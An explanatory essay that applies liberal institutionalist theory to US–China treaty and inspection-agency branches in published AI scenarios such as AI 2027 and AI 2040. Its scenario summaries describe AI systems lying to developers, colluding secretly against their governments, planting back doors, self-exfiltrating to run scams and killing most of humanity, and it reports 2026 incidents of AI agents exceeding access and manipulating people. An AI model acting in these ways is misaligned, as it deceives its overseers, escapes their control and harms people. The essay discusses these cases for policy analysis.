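# Liberal institutionalist premises behind treaty and international-agency branches in AI scenarios

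## What are treaty and agency branches, and what theory do they rest on?

An AI scenario is a written account of how advanced AI and the politics around it might develop over the coming years. It usually starts from the present and works forward through events such as new models, company decisions, government reactions and accidents. Where events could plausibly go more than one way, the story may split into branches, which share a beginning but then diverge. In some branches, rival governments, most often those of the United States and China, race to build more capable systems. In others, they cooperate by signing a treaty, founding an inspection agency or building a joint laboratory.

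Three designs recur in proposals for such cooperation. An "IAEA for AI" would be an international inspectorate for advanced AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A "CERN for AI" would be a laboratory that many states fund and run together, as European states have done with the particle physics laboratory CERN since the 1950s. A compute treaty would limit or monitor AI development by controlling chips, data centres and the size of training runs.

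The nuclear comparison gained prominence in spring 2023, when three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an IAEA for "superintelligence efforts". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment working paper *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A recent example of a compute treaty is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a scenario-writing group. Under its terms for a pause, as summarised in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China each declare their compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

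Whether any of this could happen depends largely on whether governments that distrust each other, with no authority above them to enforce a contract, can strike a bargain and keep it. Liberal institutionalism holds that they can, under certain conditions, when institutions supply information, make bargaining easier and make cheating less attractive. A treaty branch relies on claims of this kind, whether or not its author had the theory in mind.

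### Cooperation under anarchy

In international relations, "anarchy" means that no government stands above the governments of states. It does not mean disorder, since states trade, sign treaties and mostly keep them. But a state harmed by a broken promise has no court with police to enforce its rulings, so it has to rely on its own means.

The classic account of how self-interested states cooperate is Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984). The title refers to the hegemony of the United States, which after 1945 was strong enough to set up the main trade and monetary arrangements of the capitalist world. One school of theorists expected those arrangements to decay as American dominance declined, but Keohane thought cooperation could outlive it. He adopted the assumptions of the rival school, realism, that states are rational egoists who pursue only their own welfare, and set out to show that the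 realists' pessimism about cooperation does not follow from them.

He separates three situations that people often confuse. Under harmony, each government pursues its own policies without regard for the others, and those policies happen to help the others anyway. Under discord, governments see each other's policies as obstacles and none adjusts. Cooperation starts from an actual or potential conflict and occurs when governments change their behaviour to suit each other, often after bargaining and sometimes under threat. In his example, trade among friendly countries benefits every country overall, but industries that lose to imports press for protection, governments grant it, and the first result is discord.

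If both governments in an AI scenario decide, each for its own reasons, that further development is too dangerous, and both stop, their situation is one of harmony and the treaty is unnecessary. A treaty changes the outcome only if at least one government would otherwise continue.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard illustration of why two governments might carry on when both would prefer to stop. In the story behind the name, two accomplices are arrested. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither confessed than if both did. Here the players are two governments, each of which can keep to a limit on AI development or secretly break it. The numbers below are the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments of the game. The first number in each cell is government A's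 payoff, and the second is government B's.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks the limit | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. A does better by cheating either way, and B reasons the same way, so both cheat and get 1 each when they could have had 3. The dilemma depends on the order of these numbers and on 3 being more than the average of 5 and 0, which means that both do better with steady restraint than by taking turns at cheating.

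The two sides share an interest here but still fail to act on it. Keohane therefore warns against inferring a conflict of interests from every failure to cooperate. That inference would imply that the First World War served the Austrian, German and Russian empires, even though it destroyed all three.

The result changes when the same players meet repeatedly and care enough about later rounds. A player can then follow "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and afterwards copying the opponent's last move. An opponent who cheats gets 5 once, followed by a run of poor rounds. Unlike the prisoners, governments can also often withdraw their own cooperation when they discover that a partner is reneging, which reduces what the partner can gain by cheating if they discover it in time.

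Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, generalised from this game to three conditions that make cooperation more or less likely. The first is mutuality of interest, or how much the players' preferences overlap, which depends on leaders' perceptions as well as the facts. The second is the shadow of the future, or how much expected later dealings influence a decision now. This influence grows when governments look far ahead, when the stakes stay roughly regular from one round to the next, and when each side learns reliably and quickly what the other has done. The third is the number of players. With more players, it is harder to identify who cheated, and each victim would rather leave punishment to others.

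As Gan points out, a pause between the two leading AI powers would involve a large shared stake and only two players, both of which favor cooperation. The shadow of the future may not favor it. That shadow shortens sharply if either government expects to win a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose terms on all rivals, because the winner would have little to fear from later rounds.

### What a regime adds

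Repeated dealings and a small number of participants can produce cooperation without any institution. Keohane's main contribution is to explain what institutions add, and his central term is the regime. He starts from a definition that a conference of scholars had worked out: the "principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge" in one area of international relations. In the nuclear case, the principle is that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, and the norm is that members should not contribute to it. Rules set out members' rights and duties in more detail, and procedures govern how members apply and change the rules.

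A regime in this sense is broader than any one organisation. The IAEA is one organisation within the nuclear regime, and founding a similar agency for AI would not create a regime unless its members also came to expect one another to follow the rules. There may also be several agencies rather than one. By March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment judged that the search for a single institution to govern AI had faded, and it expected a "regime complex" of several overlapping institutions, with none in charge of the others.

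Keohane's explanation of why egoists would want a regime begins with an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing that a laundry hangs outdoors. The laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000, while the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the factory has every right to pollute, the laundry can offer it, say, $15,000 to stop, and both come out ahead without a regulator. The argument requires clear rules of liability, perfect information and bargaining that costs nothing, and world politics meets none of these conditions. Keohane therefore inverted Coase's result, arguing that bargains that would benefit everyone often fail where the conditions are missing, and that governments build regimes to meet those conditions a little more fully.

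Information matters most in his account. He borrows the economist George Akerlof's analysis of the used-car market, where buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one, offer less to cover the risk, and so drive honest sellers away. A government considering a treaty is in the buyer's position, because it has to judge the other side's present resources and whether the other side will keep its word once circumstances change. A regime helps by setting standards against which governments can measure each other's conduct, by giving members a secretariat that passes the same facts to all of them, and by bringing working officials into regular contact. A secretive government, whose decisions outsiders cannot observe, will therefore struggle to convince anyone of even a real commitment, and its partners will discount what it offers.

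Regimes also lower transaction costs, which are the time, effort and political trouble of reaching a bargain. Governments within a regime have a standing forum and need not renegotiate the basic rules for every new question. They can also use issue linkage more easily, giving way on one matter to gain on another. Keohane's explanation is partly bureaucratic: a trade between two subjects always leaves somebody in each capital worse off, and it is easier to win support for the deal when one department handles both subjects than when one ministry must lose for another to gain.

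The last part of the theory is reputation, which Keohane thought kept members in line better than fear of retaliation. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade accord, had invoked its provisions for retaliation once by the time he wrote, without effect. Retaliating burdens the state that does it, and a breach that does a little harm to many states gives no single victim much reason to act. A bad reputation, by contrast, harms only the offender and makes every later agreement harder to get. In a footnote, he adds a qualification from the legal scholar Philip Heymann that reputation gives a party reason to obey only when others can see what it does and can still retaliate effectively. Both conditions might fail for AI, because a covert project might escape notice and a successful one might leave nobody able to retaliate.

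Regimes are also easier to keep than to create. Agreement is hard to reach, so members have reason to tolerate an imperfect regime when the likely alternative is none. An established regime already gives them information and contacts that they would otherwise have to rebuild. Keohane used this argument to explain why the organisations at the centre of the trade and monetary regimes outlived the American dominance that had produced them.

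His evidence has limits as a guide to AI. His cases are trade, money and oil, and he expects substantial cooperation specifically among the advanced market economies, most of them military allies of the United States. A treaty between Washington and Beijing over a technology with military uses would be very different from those cases.

### Do institutions only reflect power?

Realists doubt that institutions do much even in the easier cases. Mearsheimer (1994) wrote *The False Promise of International Institutions* when Western leaders hoped to base Europe's security after the Cold War on bodies such as NATO and the European Community. He argued from five assumptions: the international system is anarchic; every state has some power to attack others; no state can be certain of another's intentions, which can turn from benign to hostile; states want above all to survive; and they think strategically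 about how to survive. He accepted that states cooperate in such a world, but argued that competition for security always limits their cooperation. In his view, institutions reflect the distribution of power and the self-interested calculations of the great powers, and matter only marginally.

If he is right, an AI inspectorate would work only as long as the strongest states wanted the outcome anyway. An author could then remove the agency from the story without changing what happens, because the balance of power between the two countries would explain the peaceful ending.

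Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied in the same journal. They accepted much of the realist picture, including that states are egoists, that nobody can enforce agreements from above, and that cooperation requires significant common interests. But they asked why governments would put so much money and reputation into institutions that do nothing. In 1990 Mearsheimer had suggested that NATO might fall apart without a Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably weaken, but by 1995 both were expanding. Keohane and Martin also used the realist point about uncertainty to support their own theory. A state that knows little about its rival has to plan for the worst, but if an institution gives it more information, it may be able to choose a policy that serves it better. The theory should therefore apply to security, including arms, as well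 as to trade, and this is the step that matters most for AI.

Keohane and Martin's evidence is real but modest. They cite Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution at sea, which found that compliance depended on the kind of rule and that new equipment requirements for tankers sharply affected deliberate discharges. They also cite John Duffield's finding that NATO's rules kept its members' conventional forces steadier than theories of power alone could explain. Neither case required a great power to give up something that might have decided a contest with its main rival. Keohane and Martin concede that institutions rarely change while everything else stays the same, which makes their effect hard to isolate.

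The two sides ended up closer than their titles suggest. Keohane and Martin claimed only that institutions make a difference in combination with power and interests. Mearsheimer took this as conceding the argument, and held that realism had "swallowed up" their theory. Logan, in *The (Perpetually) False Promise of International Institutions*, agreed and added that the theory had never been an alternative to realism. Keohane and Martin thought their theory absorbed realism instead, since it specifies when realist claims hold. The overlap is more useful for an AI scenario than the dispute, because both views imply that even a well-designed agency won't produce cooperation between governments that see no benefit in it. A scenario's author therefore has to establish those interests before the institution can have any effect.

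### What a treaty branch needs

Put together, these texts yield five premises for a branch in which rival states restrain AI by agreement:

1. Shared interest: each government expects to do better under the agreement than without it. Danger to humanity in general does not settle this, because the comparison is each government's own.
2. Repetition: both sides expect to go on dealing with each other, and neither expects to reach a position where the other's response no longer matters.
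3. Verifiability: each side can detect a violation early enough to respond. Tit for tat and reputation both depend on it.
4. Linkage where interests are unequal: if one side gains much less from restraint than the other, or loses by it, the bargain includes something else that makes up the difference.
5. Durability: the agreement survives changes in the conditions that produced it, such as a new government, a shift in the balance of power or a technical advance.

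Linkage proved useful in one of the cases that Keohane and Martin describe. When Britain sought European sanctions against Argentina during the Falklands War of 1982, the European Community's institutions tied the sanctions to a separate argument about contributions to its budget, a link that would not otherwise have existed. A laggard in AI that gives up its chance to catch up may likewise want something in return on another issue. Between two governments with matching stakes, though, linkage may be the least necessary of the five. Many states also worry about relative gains, meaning what they get compared with a rival, and a bargain that helps both may still fail for that reason.

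The premises also depend on one another. Weak verification makes a long relationship less valuable, because a partner cannot punish violations it does not detect. Fast technical change can weaken both durability and verifiability.

Institutionalists treat all of these as conditions that may fail. Keohane criticised earlier writers of his own school for proclaiming the growth of cooperation, only for events to refute them. He wrote that complementary interests are necessary for a regime but not sufficient, and that regimes that would benefit everyone may never form. In his examples, it took a dominant state to found the postwar trade and monetary regimes, and a sudden, severe crisis to bring oil-importing countries into the International Energy Agency. A regime can also serve its members without serving the world, as a cartel does. Gan's model of an AI pause doesn't guarantee cooperation either.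 Even when monitoring is cheap enough for an agreement to hold, mutual racing remains a stable outcome, and something outside the model has to explain why the two governments settle on restraint.

### Three grades of support

Scenario authors support these premises to very different degrees, which fall into three grades. A stipulated premise has no reasons given for it. An analogical premise has only a historical comparison to support it. An argued premise has a mechanism, evidence or numbers to support it.

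The premise that compliance can be verified illustrates the difference. An author who writes only that inspectors confirmed both sides' compliance has stipulated the premise. Another adds that inspectors have long done the same for nuclear material, which supports it by analogy. A third argues for it by explaining which chips the inspectors count, how large a cluster a government could hide, and how many months a covert project would need before it mattered. Readers can then dispute the individual figures.

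Some analogies are much more useful than others. Nuclear inspection is a useful guide to AI inspection to the extent that AI has counterparts to the features that made nuclear inspection work, such as scarce, detectable materials. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2024 that people who propose institutions for AI list many such models but seldom examine in detail whether they fit. Examining the fit, and saying where the comparison fails, begins to turn an analogy into an argument.

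The grades measure how well a premise is supported, not whether it is true. A stipulated premise may be correct, and a carefully argued one may rest on a bad estimate of how many chips a state can conceal. Each premise is graded separately because an author can spend pages on inspection and only one sentence on why either government signed.

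## What happens in the published treaty branches?

Three sets of scenarios published between April 2025 and July 2026 follow an agreement between the United States and China from its causes to its consequences. The AI Futures Project published the first, *AI 2027*. Three months later the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios, one of which centres on diplomacy. The AI Futures Project then published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the two governments strike a deal in 2029. *AI 2027* was a forecast and Plan A is a recommendation, but both are written as stories with dated events.

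### A treaty that two AIs negotiate

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company with the world's best AI, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems take over most of its research. Its staff then discover that the newest system, Agent-4, has been lying to them. They suspect it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using it, and the story branches depending on the result.

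In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is less capable, but it reasons in English that people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead because of this caution. To protect the company's position, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to close the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their compute, and its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

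The first chance of an agreement comes in December 2027. The two countries have AIs of similar ability, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute, and Beijing fears that it will never catch up. It wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause and the two institutions that people propose most often in real life, a "CERN for AI" and an "IAEA for AI". Both countries have been working on ways to enforce such a deal. But neither government wants to look as if it has backed down, and neither believes that the technology would reliably expose a cheating rival. They reach no agreement, and Washington tightens its controls on chip exports.

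The race continues, and in February 2028 the President asks Safer-3, a later model, for advice. Safer-3 describes three options: hold back while China pulls ahead, race to win, or compromise. The President chooses to race, judging that the two sides could probably still make a deal before a war went nuclear. Both countries set up special economic zones for robot factories, and some of the robots are weapons. By April OpenBrain has Safer-4, a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans in every field.

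When the two governments meet in June, some American delegates wear earpieces that relay Safer-4's advice, and the Chinese delegates consult their new model, DeepCent-2, on laptops. In practice the AIs steer both sides. The Americans warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China gives them access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse.

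The warning is correct. In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China and asks what it could get for betraying it. They soon agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space because it represents the stronger side, while DeepCent-2 will get the rest and leave Earth to Safer-4. For a few percent more, DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. They then write a second treaty for the public, which gives both countries nearly everything they want. Safer-4 tells the White House about both deals, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty.

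The two AIs do not trust each other either, so they need a way to enforce their bargain. They design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to uphold the treaty, along with chips that can run only Consensus-1. America and China will both replace their old chips with these, and each will check the other's progress through standard international monitoring. The plan does not require finding every chip, because once most of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war at home.

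Both governments accept the deal because the AIs have made a convincing case that verification will work, the pace of change frightens people, and voters want an agreement. Chip factories start converting in August, and the two countries upgrade their data centres in step so that neither gains by backing out halfway. By October the new chips are a significant minority of the total. The Vice President, who had been trailing badly in the polls, wins the November election.

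The treaty prevents a war, but the Chinese government soon falls. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread through China, and the party's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress the protests. A bloodless coup follows, and then elections. Similar changes happen in other countries, which join a federal world government that carries the United Nations' name but is plainly under American control.

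In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. In November 2027, DeepCent is three months behind. China's General Secretary fears both American power and misaligned AI, and offers large concessions for a treaty to pause development. Most of the American public favours talks, but OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning, and the President agrees.

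After another year of military build-up, the two governments agree in 2029 to end the arms race and replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, again named Consensus-1. They swap their chips under international monitoring. This time both of the AIs that design Consensus-1 are misaligned, and it inherits their goals. It waits until humans have handed over most of their power, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Both endings contain a treaty with similar mechanisms, and the main difference is whether the American AI that negotiates it is aligned.

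### An agreement after an accident

In the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios, human officials do the bargaining. The Centre's *The future of AI* arranges the scenarios by how fast AI advances and how far one dominant developer controls it. Each scenario has two endings, so policymakers can test a policy against ten possible futures. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains the full stories.

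In the Diplomacy scenario, cooperation begins among scientists. In 2026 a safety-minded American company publishes worrying research, including a paper on one of its own models, which developed a tendency to seek power and nearly copied itself to an outside server. Politicians take little notice, but American, European and Chinese researchers start working more closely together. That September, Britain and Canada hold an AI Security Summit. The organisers do not formally invite China, but many of its leading researchers attend, and the summit sets up a working group on how to verify future AI treaties.

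A year later FrontierAI, the leading American company, releases Nova, an AI agent that can work across people's devices and software. Some months earlier, Nova had helped the company's engineers improve their security and had secretly left itself back doors into their systems. In late 2027 a user keeps pressing it to make fast profits from cryptocurrency. Nova finds one of the back doors, copies itself to rented servers in several countries and starts running scams. The copies make about $140,000, mostly through phishing and theft from digital wallets, before FrontierAI, the US military's Cyber Command and the large cloud companies shut them down.

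The damage is small, but the political effect is large. The President asks American companies to pause new deployments, and governments gather for another summit in Washington in early 2028. They agree to pool money for alignment research and announce a Global AI Security Institute in London. The European Commission pledges 35% of the computing power in its new AI "gigafactories" to safety and security research, under an EU body known as "CERN for AI". Governments also discuss a UN agency modeled on the IAEA, but cannot decide whether to create a new agency or add an AI branch to the IAEA itself.

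The American and Chinese companies then go back to building more capable systems. In February 2029 another American company, EthosAI, announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe enough to release. Its filters catch 95% of attempts to get around the model's safeguards, but a single success could help terrorists make a biological weapon. EthosAI asks both governments to ban all models above a certain capability level, including those that companies use only internally, because it fears humans could lose control of an AI while they are still training it.

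The President's advisers disagree about whether AI or China is the greater threat. Neither leader will stop research at home and risk falling behind, and neither can rule out a secret project on the other side. The leaders use a hotline set up after the Nova incident to reach a narrower deal. Both countries will stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public, tighten security at data centres and ban open-source models trained with more than 10^27 operations. Companies and the armed forces may continue development internally. Both governments publicly call the deal a breakthrough, though they privately know how much it leaves out.

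The story splits here. In the ending called Licensed Utopia, research makes the deal easier to extend. AI coders help scientists protect models against misuse, and both countries relax the ban enough for companies to run newer models in their most secure data centres. In October 2029, FrontierAI finds a way to detect deception inside a model. Six months later, the international research community announces a method for preventing AIs from secretly working against their developers, in which older, trusted models check newer ones.

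Governments then spend a year debating how to apply these methods everywhere. In 2031 the United States, the European Union, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty that creates a licensing system. Companies may develop AI up to a set level of capability, which the members review each year and can raise by a supermajority vote. To get a licence, a company must use standard alignment techniques and accept audits and site inspections. Licensed companies also pay a fee and a 25% tax on AI, and the members divide the revenue by a formula based on population and development needs. The IAEA expands to enforce the rules because there is too little time to create a new agency.

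In September 2032 the members raise the limit for the first time. A country outside the treaty then tries to steal a model from a licensed company. The attack fails, but investigators find that someone had blackmailed two researchers into revealing technical secrets. The members temporarily suspend new licences and tighten security. When the story ends, they are still arguing over a European proposal to keep the most advanced models in public data centres. The world economy is growing 7% a year, and unemployment is rising where workers have weak protection.

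In the other ending, Unstable Pause, the 2029 agreement gets no stronger. AI becomes more capable, but alignment research falls behind, partly because new models no longer reason in readable text. The agreement also slows this research by barring companies from releasing their best models, so safety researchers at universities and foreign institutes cannot study them. Diplomats consider chips with built-in monitoring, which might let both countries verify a full halt, but they worry that someone could disable the monitors or make ordinary chips in secret. Some American officials think that AI could give one side a decisive edge in a war over Taiwan within two years.

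In July 2031 FrontierAI's chief executive urges a new President to reconsider the restrictions. The government announces a twelve-month pilot in which a limited number of AI research agents will work on approved scientific projects in classified data centres cut off from outside networks. China announces its own pilot within days. Both governments describe the pilots as a way to build confidence, but their generals treat them as a race to gain a scientific advantage before the moratorium review.

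### A deal before the emergency

Plan A has no equivalent of the Nova incident. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 unless Washington and Beijing acted. Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, summarise the deal as a ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The deal still allows slower progress. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development under the deal would take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

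*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) tells the story year by year. In 2027 Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the American election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the country's military budget. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the text, explains that a series of startling new models has persuaded the US government that it is losing control. The government also believes it cannot slow down alone without letting China overtake it. In 2029 the President publicly calls for an end to the race and proposes international cooperation. China, which has similar worries about AI and also fears losing, accepts.

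Hamamoto describes the early terms as crude but easy to verify. Large data centre owners and chip suppliers publicly declare their purchases and sales. The two countries inspect each other, and by the end of the year each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Both countries also halt all new training. People can still use existing models, while technicians fit data centres with devices that show whether anyone is training a new one. Most of the world joins before the year ends, and the members call their arrangement the Consortium.

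Research starts again in 2030 under four principles. The Consortium will slow progress whenever it needs more time to be confident of safety. Developers must make nearly all AI research public, although people's ordinary use of AI remains private. Companies in many countries should be able to reach the frontier, so that power is not concentrated in a few. Progress should come mainly from more compute rather than better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm.

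Existing companies continue to train the models. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China limit the models' capabilities and raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount. Other countries have little formal say, but they follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth.

A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes an episode set in 2031 that shows how the Consortium settles a dispute. A Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it because they check a model's safety by studying it before release, and those checks would mean little if the model could later gain new abilities. Chinese regulators see no danger. The dispute reaches the President, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain and threaten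 each other until Xi agrees to a ban, provided America adopts one too. In general, the Consortium bans a practice when most countries think it unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power. One of the authors replied to the review that they had debated how much structure to give the system and had preferred to leave it loose.

Under these rules, economic output rises by about 50% in 2032, and from 2033 fees on compute and robots pay for a "citizen's dividend". By 2034 the world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100 chips, and each side can destroy the other's compute if the deal breaks down. A second pause begins in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops increasing AI's capabilities for several years. During the pause, companies and governments use the AIs they already have for alignment research, keep them in guarded data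 centres and have AIs of different origins watch one another.

Researchers come to treat alignment as an established science in 2038, and people begin to trust the AIs in 2039. In 2040 regulators gradually loosen the limits, and a careful advance towards superintelligence resumes. By then humans have handed over so many institutions and so much equipment that they could no longer shut all the AIs down. In Astral Codex Ten's account, elected or party leaders still make policy, but aligned AIs control the nuclear weapons and can refuse an order to launch them. The deal's central limits disappear without drama once the Consortium believes they have served their purpose.

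### Failed offers and a coalition without China

The same sets also contain stories in which the rivals never reach an agreement. In Özcan and colleagues' Arms Race scenario, the United States combines its three leading AI companies in a secret military project. China steals several of their models in 2027 and catches up for a time, but falls behind again. An American cyberattack in February 2028 sets China's programme back by a month. In July the Chinese President offers on television to pause military AI development and links the offer to China's actions in the Taiwan Strait. Britain and India try to arrange talks, but the United States refuses, arguing that neither side could verify the pause. In one ending, Hot War, Chinese troops land in Taiwan a month later. The alternative, Multipolar World, ends with an uneasy balance between rival blocs.

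In the Plateau, another scenario in the set, countries adopt common rules without a treaty. In its Decentralised Mayhem ending, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful model that anyone can download. Uncensored versions spread online, hackers use them, and cybercrime surges. The United States, the European Union and China respond with matching national laws against the open release of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The next AI summit still attracts mostly Western governments, and the major powers often ignore attacks on their rivals.

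The AI Futures Project's document includes short accounts of other choices Washington could make in 2029. Under Plan B, which Hamamoto summarises, the President invites friendly countries into an American-led coalition. Members that follow its rules get access to the most advanced AI, and countries that stay out become adversaries. The United States merges its main AI companies into one project under the President's control. Its partners ask how they can check that America is obeying the rules too, but Washington will not let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The coalition's rivalry with China escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. By 2031 the President faces pressure to choose between handing control to the AIs and moving closer to war.

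The dates in the table are those inside the stories.

| Set and branch | Date | Trigger | Parties | Institution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | July 2028 | Arms race, then DeepCent-2's secret offer | United States and China, through their AIs | Consensus-1, on chips that run nothing else | No war; China's government falls around 2030 and a US-controlled world government forms |
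| *AI 2027*, race ending | 2029 | Military build-up | United States and China, through their AIs | Consensus-1 | The AI kills almost everyone in 2030 |
| Özcan and colleagues, Licensed Utopia | Limited deal in early 2029; full treaty in 2031 | Nova incident and EthosAI's warning, then advances in alignment | United States and China; later the EU and dozens of others | Licensing system under an expanded IAEA | Licensed AI brings fast growth; disputes over access and security continue |
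| Özcan and colleagues, Unstable Pause | Limited deal in early 2029 | Nova incident and EthosAI's warning | United States and China | No joint inspectorate | Both countries begin rival pilots in 2031 |
| Özcan and colleagues, Arms Race | July 2028 | China's fear of American superiority | China offers a pause; the United States refuses | None | War over Taiwan, or a balance between blocs |
| Hamamoto on Plan A | 2029 | Washington concludes that it is losing control of AI | United States and China, then most of the world | The Consortium | Capabilities pause in 2035; careful move towards superintelligence in 2040 |
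| Hamamoto on Plan B | 2029 | Washington seeks a larger lead over China | United States and its partners | Coalition around one American AI project | Sabotage and pressure for war by 2031 |

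## Why would both governments sign?

Each government will sign only if it expects to do better with a treaty than without one, and two AI rivals may rarely both expect that at the same time. The leading country gives up more by stopping, and the trailing country may suspect that a freeze will keep it behind.

In the published branches, fear usually brings the two governments together. Özcan and colleagues list "A crisis sparks international cooperation" among the baseline assumptions of their Diplomacy scenario. Startling new models prompt cooperation in Plan A, and a military build-up prompts it in *AI 2027*.

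### Crises as a trigger

A crisis can make leaders more willing to sign by convincing them that unrestrained AI threatens their own country. It also brings the subject to presidents and prime ministers, who can make concessions that their officials can't.

Governments have sometimes reached agreements within months of a crisis or accident. In the ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline and, together with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention that obliges them to warn each other of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The IAEA had published guidelines on the same subject the year before, which helped.

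But these agreements required little of governments. The hotline and the convention committed them to communicate, and the test ban left both superpowers free to test underground, which they did for more than 25 years. Alarm was not enough to produce an agreement when the stakes were higher. In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, refused terms that would have ended its programme before the Americans gave up their weapons, and it tested a bomb in 1949.

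### The Washington Naval Treaty

Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* draws a similar lesson from the naval race that continued after the First World War. The victors kept building battleships even though the war had just shown how destructive such rivalries could be and the new ships were straining their economies. In Leicht's account, they stopped only when political incentives shifted: Britain could no longer afford the race, and the United States had little need for more naval power.

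The treaty they signed in Washington in February 1922 set the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It also stopped most construction of new battleships for ten years. Japan had its own financial reasons to sign, since its navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget. The limits lasted until Japan withdrew at the end of 1936.

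There is little sign of this kind of pressure in AI yet. Treasuries paid for battleships, but companies and their investors pay for most data centres, so the cost of the race does not push finance ministers to seek an end to it. Plan A is closer to the naval case because it involves enormous spending on data centres, but in that scenario Washington acts much more out of fear of losing control of AI than because of the expense.

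Leicht concludes that meaningful preventive treaties on AI are nearly impossible. The United States can regulate its own companies on its own. A verifiable deal would require both powers to expose secrets they increasingly guard. Governments also keep changing their minds about what AI is and why it matters, so a compromise that takes years to negotiate may no longer suit anyone once it is ready. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical market regulation and nearly failed once AI became a political issue.

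Leicht instead expects a series of narrow deals that leaders strike in a hurry after something has gone wrong. The model is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which addressed one risk from one country and won the support of China and Russia. The response to Chernobyl also fits this pattern. If Leicht is right, a scenario can reasonably have a crisis lead to a hotline or a ban on one dangerous practice, but a comprehensive licensing system or a halt to all training would need much more explanation.

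### Alarm and agreement in 2026

Events in 2026 provide a small test. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to closed parts of an Australian government portal. In August news emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes both incidents, along with the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic then called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI.

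Both governments at first took warnings about AI as an attempt to slow them down. Donald Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while the Chinese leadership and media called the warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fearmongering to help the United States. Scenarios in which a crisis persuades both governments at once leave out this initial suspicion.

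The tone soon changed. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and create a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

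*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May. This was before the Australian incident, so the incidents did not start the talks, though they may have sped them up or turned them towards alerts. Former American officials also gave Chow a more self-interested reason for talking, which was that Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

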